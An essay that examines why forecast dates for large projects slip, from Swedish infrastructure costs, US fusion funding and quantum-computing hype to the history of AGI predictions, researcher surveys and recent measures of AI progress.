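Suppose that planners overestimate as often as they underestimate across all the projects they consider. Projects with accidentally low estimates are more likely to win approval, so underestimates will be more common than overestimates among the projects that governments build. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) tested this in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the official figures as true, added random errors, and had a computer choose the 100 projects that appeared to be the best value.

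When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the chosen projects overran by about 15 per cent on average. At 50 per cent they overran by about 30 per cent, even though no deception was involved, and this was close to the average that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found. Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume the size of the errors, since nobody learns what an unbuilt project would have cost. They also accepted that deception happens, and wrote that they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but could not refute his conclusion.

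The same effect applies to dates. Suppose that five honest teams estimate a task that will really take 20 years, and that their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years. The lowest of five such estimates falls 1.16 standard deviations below the average, so the shortest estimate will typically be

20 − 1.16 × 5 ≈ 14.2 years.

A funder who picks that team accepts a date that is nearly six years too early. If the funder holds new competitions as the work proceeds, and the errors stay at a quarter of the remaining time, each winner will promise a wait about 71 per cent as long as the true one. The promised date then moves later by 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 years each year.

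| Competing teams | Shortest estimate, on average (years) | Slippage rate if the funder always picks the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 10.7 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.63 |

Selection can therefore make a project several years late, but even with 100 bidders it produces a slippage rate well below the rate of about 1 in NASA's Mars dates. Dishonesty has no such limit, since a team that promises success "in five years" at every funding round has a slippage rate of exactly 1.

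Early approval makes both problems worse. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimates rose by 28 per cent on average between early and late planning, but costs rose by only about 7 per cent after the final go-ahead. The government rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan, so those who stood to benefit had a reason to keep the first estimate low. Research programmes can be hard to cancel too. In 1988, for example, the Senate rescued the artificial heart contracts.

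### Fusion and the price of a date

Fusion power would come from forcing light atomic nuclei together in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, at around 100 million degrees. The leading design for holding the plasma is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets. In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published a plan for developing such reactors, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. It had five versions because the government had not decided how much to spend.

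| Version | Pace | First demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | 20.1 |

Going faster did not raise the total cost until the last version, because a shorter programme pays its staff for fewer years. But it required much more money each year.

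The promised date did not recede at first. ERDA's reference date of 1998 was in the middle of the range that David J. Rose had given in 1968. Funding was growing quickly at the time, from $33.3 million in 1972 to $166.3 million in 1976, according to *Starpower*, a report on the American programme.

In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration fusion plant around the end of the century. Dean, who chaired the planning committee in 1976, writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the government never carried it out. In 1990 an official panel recommended a new date of 2025 and an annual budget rising to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided 40 per cent less for 1996 than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences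 Program*.

By 1997 the U.S. fusion budget had fallen to $225 million. After inflation, that was about half the 1976 level and less than a sixth of what version II had called for in 1997. In a New Yorker article quoted by Steger (2021), the British physicist Steven Cowley said that the United States had spent close to the most it could without ever achieving fusion power.

From 1976 to 1990 the target date moved from 1998 to 2025, a slip of 27 years in 14, or about 1.9 years per year. ERDA had said that much of this delay would happen given the budgets. Without the budgets, the slip looks even worse than "always thirty years away".

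Lack of work can't explain the whole delay, though. If everyone had stopped work in 1976, the reactor would still have been 22 years away in 1990, which gives 2012. The panel's date was 2025, 13 years later. The panel was planning for smaller budgets than those in ERDA's version III, but it may also have thought that more work remained.

### What money alone would not have bought

ERDA's dates depended on physics results as well as money. Within version III, good results would have brought a tokamak reactor forward to 1995, disappointing ones would have delayed it to 2005, and poor ones would have led to a reassessment. Dean writes that plasma proved much harder to contain than scientists had first hoped. A crash programme in 1976 might also have built the wrong type of reactor. In a review of plans for a large test reactor, the Energy Research Advisory Board (ERAB 1986) warned that settling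 on the conventional tokamak too early might delay an attractive commercial reactor, because the tokamak might not be the best design.

Better-funded projects have slipped too. The nuclear weapons programme funded the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers to compress pellets of fuel. The facility aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010 and succeeded in December 2022. The pellet released 3.15 megajoules after absorbing 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

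ITER, an international tokamak in France, has had far more money than any earlier fusion machine. In 2006 its partners expected to switch it on in 2016. Their 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034, so the start date slipped by an average of one year per year, although the machine should be more complete when it starts. Manufacturing faults and the pandemic caused many of the recent delays, so ITER is better evidence of difficult engineering than of unsolved physics.

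At the end of 2026, no fusion plant supplies a grid. Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025 and have promised much earlier dates than ITER's. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in 2024 that it would open a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s. Commonwealth had planned to produce net energy in a test machine by 2025, but that year it was aiming for 2027.

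### Promotional words in grant applications

Grant applications provide larger samples than fusion does. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* compares funded and rejected applications to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, the US National Institutes of Health and the US National Science Foundation. In the typical application, about one word in 100 was promotional, with more in the first and last 500 words. Funded applications contained significantly more of these words than rejected ones.

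*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* covers more than 11,000 biomedical applications. After allowing for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, it reports that promotional language could raise the odds of funding by over 50 per cent. Odds are not the same as probability. If one application in five normally succeeds, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Raising them by half gives 0.375, and a probability of

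0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 27 per cent.

An increase from 20 to 27 per cent would matter a great deal to an applicant if the words caused it, but they may not have. Promotional language is also associated with more novel proposals and more heavily cited papers, so some applicants may use stronger words because they have better ideas. An experiment could test whether the words themselves have an effect by giving reviewers copies of the same proposal that differ only in those words.

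The studies also counted words rather than promised dates. A scientist can call a project "groundbreaking" without saying when it will finish, so the results make it more plausible that early dates win money but do not test that claim.

### Promises that become requirements

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described in the 1990s how a promise can turn into an obligation. Researchers point to something a new technology might do. Funders and companies start to treat it as an opportunity and put it on their agendas, and the researchers receive money and some protection from critics. In return, the researchers have to deliver, and withdrawing the promised date would endanger the project.

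In 2006 Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, reviewed research on expectations about new technologies. They argued that expectations help create the future they describe because they attract money and allies. They also discussed evidence that people at some distance from the laboratory are often more certain about a technology than the people working on it.

Fusion fits this account quite well. ERDA's five versions became a single national goal in the 1980 law, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) later described its mid-1970s plan as dedicated to a working reactor by 2000. The conditions could disappear without anyone lying. But the theory fits successes and failures about equally well, so it explains why people keep making promises better than it predicts which promises they will keep.

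### Warnings about quantum hype

People in quantum computing have made similar complaints about their own field. Ezratty (2025), in *Sorting out the confusion on quantum computing utility*, blames overpromising on how research and companies are funded, on governments' desire for technological independence, and on analysts and the media. As an example, he cites the claim that a "utility era" had arrived, which was based partly on a chemistry calculation with two logical qubits.

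In *Fifty-one Quantum Scientists Just Admitted*, Hagar describes a paper by Masoud Mohseni, formerly of Google, and 50 co-authors. One of its charts compares the industry's expectation of a million physical qubits by 2030 with actual progress, which is about a hundred times lower. According to the chart, a million qubits is several decades away at the present pace. Hagar thinks leaving Google allowed Mohseni to be franker, and argues that money usually changes scientists' tone rather than making them lie.

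This is Hagar's interpretation, and he is a critic who has written a book arguing the same case. He acknowledges that the paper also promotes a product of Mohseni's new company, and that it gives 2030 to 2035 as a possible date for a useful machine if manufacturing improves. A million qubits is a less important target than it was, because several designs for breaking RSA-2048 now need fewer than 100,000.

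Hagar also reports a warning from nine Google scientists led by Ryan Babbush and Robbie King that hype about timelines and applications could use up the public's trust. They call this a collective-action problem. A company that exaggerates may keep the investment it attracts, while the whole field shares the damage when the public loses trust.

### Do people with money at stake give shorter dates?

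Forecasts by the heads of large technology companies are weak evidence that commercial interest shortens predicted dates. According to Ezratty, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, whose companies build quantum computers, recently said that useful ones were years away, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said decades. But Nvidia sells the conventional chips that quantum computers would have to beat, so Huang had an interest too, and the four had not agreed on what "useful" meant.

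Other cases in this history give mixed evidence. James Shannon was more cautious about the artificial heart than Joshua Lederberg, even though Shannon had more to gain. Experts and non-experts have given broadly similar dates for AGI, although many of the experts depended on research funding.

Even if insiders clearly predicted earlier dates than outsiders, that would not prove that money was the cause. The students in Buehler's research also predicted earlier finishes for themselves than observers did, and none of them was raising funds. A better test would track whether the same kind of forecast changes when the reward for optimism does.

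American forecasts of transit cost and ridership offer a close parallel. For years cities competed for scarce federal money, which gave forecasters a reason to exaggerate ridership, according to the American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA*. Later, local officials began using the forecasts for their own decisions, and forecasters came under pressure to make their assumptions public. Voulgaris (2017) studied 67 completed projects and found that forecasts of cost and ridership improved steadily as their purpose moved away from promotion. Some of the improvement in cost estimates came from cities choosing more modest projects rather than from better incentives.

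Eliasson cites Norwegian research in which outside checks on initial cost estimates greatly reduced overruns. These results suggest that incentives affect forecasts, but they concern forecasts of costs and passenger numbers. The evidence that people seeking funding promise earlier dates for solving research problems is mostly anecdotal.

### The case for ambitious dates

An early date can be useful even if it is wrong. Chip manufacturers treated Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, as a shared timetable. Suppliers of machines and materials could plan their investments for the same year because they expected everyone else to be ready by then. Kennedy's deadline similarly gave contractors on the Moon programme a common date to work towards.

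Deadlines can also make people work faster. Suppose a team would take 20 years to finish a device under a realistic schedule but 16 under a 10-year one. The team would miss its deadline by six years but still finish four years sooner than under the realistic schedule.

Some forecasters have defended low estimates by saying that a generous budget encourages contractors to waste money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a false estimate can lead a government to start a project that is not worth its true cost, or to choose it over a better one. A false date can distort decisions in the same way, since a health agency that expects an artificial heart in five years may spend less on alternatives than one that expects to wait thirty.

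A project can get most of the benefit of an early date without misleading its funder. Engineers can work towards 2030 while their managers tell the funder that 2036 is more likely. But a rival may promise 2030 to both its engineers and the funder.

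## The record of predicted dates for AGI

The best-known early dates came from researchers who had no AI company to finance, whereas several people who now predict AGI also raise money to build it. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a speech Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The two men predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

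None of the four predictions was about AGI. Simon and Newell did expect computers to handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, but they gave no date beyond "in a visible future", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, advised a professor who wanted to cite the predictions to read the entire article.

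### Dates from individuals

In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later denied having said it, but the journalist, Brad Darrach, also reported that other researchers commonly said they needed 15 years.

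Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2029 as his date for AGI, and he has kept to it. His usual criterion is the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Language models already pass short versions. In an experiment in San Diego, reported in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass by 2029, but the bet uses a much harder version, with two-hour interviews.

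| Forecaster and year | What was to arrive | Date given | Horizon (years) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer that fools 30% of judges for five minutes | About 2000 | 50 | Late; convincingly met in the 2020s |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer as chess champion | 1967 | 10 | Late; 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | 20 | Passed, not met |
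| Minsky (disputed), 1970 | The general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | 3 to 8 | Passed, not met |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | 30 to 37 | First date passed, second pending |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI that passes a Turing test | 2029 | 30 | Pending; never moved |
| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025 to 2028 | 16 to 19 | Pending; hardly moved |

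Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has been almost as consistent as Kurzweil. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported in December 2009 that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 and was 90 per cent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, whose peak was at 2025 and whose mean was at 2028. Counting from the start of 2012, the peak was 13 years away and the mean 16. For a log-normal curve, the even-chance point is then

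16^(2/3) × 13^(1/3) ≈ 14.9 years

away, or about the end of 2026. By his own forecast, human-level AI therefore had roughly an even chance of existing by now.

Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, meaning a system with basic sight, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learnt rather than programmed. DeepMind's own Gato may have been the first to come close, in 2022, which would make this milestone a few years late.

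Forecasters set nearly all of the expired dates in the table before 1971. Later forecasters mostly allowed more time, so their dates are only now arriving. There were exceptions in both periods. RAND's 1964 panel looked 26 years ahead, giving 1990 as the date for a machine that does very well on IQ tests. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 paper in which J. Storrs Hall, who later wrote a book about flying cars, expected AI to be replacing scientists within a decade.

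### A database and its spreadsheet error

Famous quotations are a poor sample of predictions because people rarely repeat cautious ones. Armstrong and Sotala drew 95 dated predictions from a collection of 257 predictions about AI. About a third of the 95 gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen had failed by 2012, and their horizons were similar to those of the rest. The other 80 do not count as successes, because their dates had not yet arrived.

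Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts gave almost identical horizons. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, and both men agree. They took the column for a list of experts, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, therefore counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of general intelligence, did not. Kurzweil appeared in both groups. The error does not affect the cluster at 16 to 25 years, but the comparison between experts and non-experts means very little.

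Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but AGI researchers seem more optimistic than their colleagues. They may know more about the problem, but it is at least as likely that people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it.

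AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace belongs to, also cleaned the collection. It removed duplicates, survey medians entered as individual predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. After these removals and a few additions, 65 predictions remained. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar horizons. This fits the old joke that AGI always stays the same number of years away, but it is limited evidence because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for horizons to change.

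The six predictions from before 1980 were different. All of them fell below the median horizon of 30 years, and if each had been equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of that would be

(1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent.

The earliest forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. People who volunteered a date in public also tended to give one about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, so a history built on quotations will exaggerate the field's optimism. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, which is evidence against the popular explanation that forecasters are optimistic because they want AGI to arrive in time to save their own lives.

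### Surveys of researchers

Surveys collect answers to the same question from many people, including those without an exciting prediction to announce. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, ran an early one in 1972, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran another in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts lists the later ones in a table.

| Survey | People who answered | What machines had to do | Median date |
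|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 | Show adult human-level intelligence | 2022 |
| 2012–13 | 170 | Do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | Do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker | 2059 |
| 2022 | 738, of whom 461 on this question | As in 2016 | 2060 |
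| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 on this question | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 1972 date is approximate, because respondents chose from a few fixed periods and the median answer was 50 years. The 2012–13 date is not comparable with the ones below it, because that survey used "most professions", an easier target than "every task", and included people from conferences devoted to AGI.

The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 make the best series. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that the 2022 survey repeated the wording of 2016 and drew respondents from the same two machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes nearly identical questions. The median predicted date moved one year nearer in the first six years, a slippage rate of about −0.17, and 13 years nearer in the following year, a rate of about −13. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 2059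 for the 2022 survey and describes a drop of eight years since 2016, but that is the drop in the wait, from 45 years to 37. Six years had passed between the surveys, so on these figures the date itself moved only two years nearer.

These medians do not track the same people over time. Only about 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016, and between 15 and 21 per cent of those invited replied each time. The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, with room for judgement at both steps.

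The formula for a constant slippage rate gives wildly different answers depending on where the series starts. In 2023 the horizon was 24 years.

| Compared with the survey of | Slippage rate up to 2023 | Arrival if the rate had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 0.49 | 2070 |
| 2012–13 | 0.7 | 2103 |
| 2016 | −2 | 2031 |
| 2022 | −13 | 2025 |

Machines did not become better and cheaper than people at every task in 2025, the last date predicted. The other three dates are no more trustworthy.

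Nearer milestones provide some check on the respondents' accuracy. In 2022 they thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they said 2025, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI could definitely do it by 2024. The largest miss came from another survey, in December 2024, whose median respondent expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematical problem in about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

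### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The forecasting site Metaculus publishes running median forecasts for the arrival of two versions of AGI. The weaker version requires a system that can pass a short Turing test, do well on a school exam and play a video game. The stronger version also requires it to assemble a model car. In October 2022 the medians were 2028 and 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. By February 2026 they were February 2028 and July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). The median for the weaker version had stayed at 2028, while the median for the stronger version had moved about two years earlier for each year that passed.

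The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, uses a stricter definition. Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Conditional on that happening, the median date was 2050, with a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

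The 2050 is conditional, so it is earlier than an ordinary even-chance date. To reach 50 per cent overall, the conditional probability has to reach

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent,

which lies halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, at about 2057. That is more than twenty years later than the stronger Metaculus date from February, but the two questions describe different machines.

Company leaders predict much earlier dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Kanchwala notes that earlier in the year he had said three to five, although other outlets give longer figures for the same months. His date had therefore moved about a year nearer. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, or between January 2027 and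 January 2028.

Legg now distinguishes two levels of AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and full AGI can do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports the higher estimate he gave on 25 November. Whether the date he gave in 2009 has held depends on which level he meant by "human-level". It has not slipped if he meant minimal AGI, but if he meant full AGI, it has moved to between 2031 and 2034, a slippage rate of at most about 0.35.

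Other forecasters have changed direction. When the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of about 2028 for AGI. By that November he was saying about 2030. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75 per cent in July.

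The predicted dates then became much earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed the work. In August, even the most bullish of them had seen only a 50 per cent chance of such an AI before 2029. They also saw a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), largely because AI was helping with the research. Under even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent,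 so the model was wrong, and they had only preliminary ideas about why.

Recent short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers could have forecast well by expecting anything the leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

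AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd, with one success among five settled predictions. Its misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the most prominent public predictions, while Todd mostly scored panels that answered set questions. Both results could hold if prominent forecasters expect advances too early and panels expect them too late. Todd's sample is also limited, because benchmark scores are much easier to predict and check than AGI. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

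### Has AGI already arrived?

If Jensen Huang is right that AGI arrived in September 2026, the record of predicted dates ends there. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted his remark, with the tests that researchers have proposed. One test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning from step to step. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

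Some of the evidence that AGI has arrived also combines the work of several machines. A stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra checked it. In the scoring of artificial hearts, a goal counted as met only when a single device met every condition. By the same rule, another model's discovery does not count as evidence that Astra is AGI.

The answer then depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, which would make it years old. Simon's 1965 wording includes manual work, so no system confined to a computer can satisfy it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out manual work but requires strong performance in every other occupation, and Astra probably does not qualify because its scores are uneven. Legg's minimal AGI is the closest case. He proposes that a system should pass all the typical human tasks,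 and that teams with full access to its workings should then spend months looking for a weak point without finding one. In late November, more than two months after Astra's release, he still spoke of minimal AGI as being in the future.

Huang and Hassabis may therefore be disagreeing largely about what "AGI" means. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, as does OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also thinks AGI is here. Huang sells the chips, Brockman's company sells the model, and Hassabis runs a competitor. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, gave Huang a more useful reply by citing a list of ten varied tasks that he and Miles Brundage had agreed on earlier. They had specified that a system completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

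### Where AGI fits the pattern, and where it does not

AGI was a deferred goal for its first fifty years or so. Simon's predicted date of 1985 passed, as did the 15 years predicted by Darrach's researchers, and research continued. Surveys show the same pattern. In 1972 the median researcher expected human-level AI in about 2022, and in 2022 the median prediction was 2060. The date had moved 38 years later in 50 years, a slippage rate of 0.76, close to the 0.73 for Musk's dates for a crew on Mars. Differences in the surveys' wording may account for part of the shift.

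Predicted dates for AGI have receded less since 2022. Kurzweil's date and the earlier version of Legg's have stayed the same, even as they went from decades away to a few years away, and the median dates from researchers and forecasting sites have stayed the same or moved nearer. Intermediate results in mathematics and programming have also come earlier than most forecasters expected, which seldom happened in work on artificial hearts or on sending people to Mars. Formal priors such as Davidson's exclude these results by design, because they are estimates of AGI's chances based on the decades that have passed without it.

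The new dates may still be wrong, even when the forecaster has been consistent, as Kurzweil has. Recent forecasts are also not independent, because forecasters read the same reports and one another's predictions. Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2028 to about 2030 and then back to about 2028. The first revision made his forecast less accurate if AGI arrives before 2029, and the second did if it arrives after 2029. Predicted dates for other delayed goals have also moved earlier and then later. In 2022 Musk predicted a crewed Mars landing in 2029. In 2024 he changed the date to 2028, and in 2026 he said 2031 at the earliest.

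## How AGI differs from goals that depend on hardware

The way AI is developed is a better reason to treat AGI as an exception than predicted dates that hold steady or move nearer, which aren't enough by themselves. AI is largely software, so developers can change it, try again quickly and measure how much it improves. They can sell it before it is finished and use it in their own research, and no regulator has to approve the first success. Each of these claims is at least partly true, but each faces a serious objection.

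### Trying again

Cohn and his colleagues took eight and a half years to test pairs of pumps in 68 animals. Engineers whose Mars lander crashes have to wait for the next launch window, 26 months after the last. A programmer can usually fix a mistake and run the program again the same day.

The largest AI models take longer to train. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns by predicting large amounts of text, needs a large data centre, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the biggest runs. Even so, a company doing these runs back to back could finish six to eight between two Mars launch windows, and a failed run would lose money without killing anyone.

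Most experiments are also much smaller. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 to see which had improved more. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations to train each model. A large modern run uses roughly 10²⁶, ten million times that limit. Using tests less expensive than any available to heart researchers, they found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

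Small tests can mislead, though. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some improvements may appear only in large models, in which case progress would depend on expensive runs. AI was also software in 1965, when Simon expected machines to do any human work by 1985, and his prediction failed even though researchers could rerun their programs. Quick retries help once researchers have a promising idea and a computer powerful enough to test it.

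### What the measurements show

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, judged by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives about two seconds for GPT-2 and three hours for GPT-5, a 5,400-fold increase. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the horizon doubled about every

78 / log₂ 5,400 ≈ 6.3 months.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which probably reflects more recent models.

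The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, the date when a model reaches a given level would then be off by about five months.

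Statisticians have raised other doubts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that the growth is exponential. In November, METR still found some abilities improving exponentially.

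AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem decades earlier than researchers had expected, and its training data could not have contained the answer because nobody had one.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than the fall of about 0.07 over the previous three years.

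gw suspects that much of this was catching up. OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining for two years, and a model in March 2026 used two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power waiting. If so, the steep fall may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, who doubts it but notes that the sample of unseen text was small.

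Loss also misses much of the progress in capability. Mowshowitz observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved through later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the reverse case, a sudden fall in loss with no matching break in two indices of capability. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output.

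Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit on development.

Progress also comes from better algorithms, but estimates of how fast they improve vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that matched an earlier capability level with the least training compute, and estimates a reduction of 16 to 60 times a year. It also cites an earlier estimate of three times a year for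 pretraining. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to a gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods | 1.9 times | 7.3 |
| Earlier estimate | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models, all software | 6 times | 2.6 |
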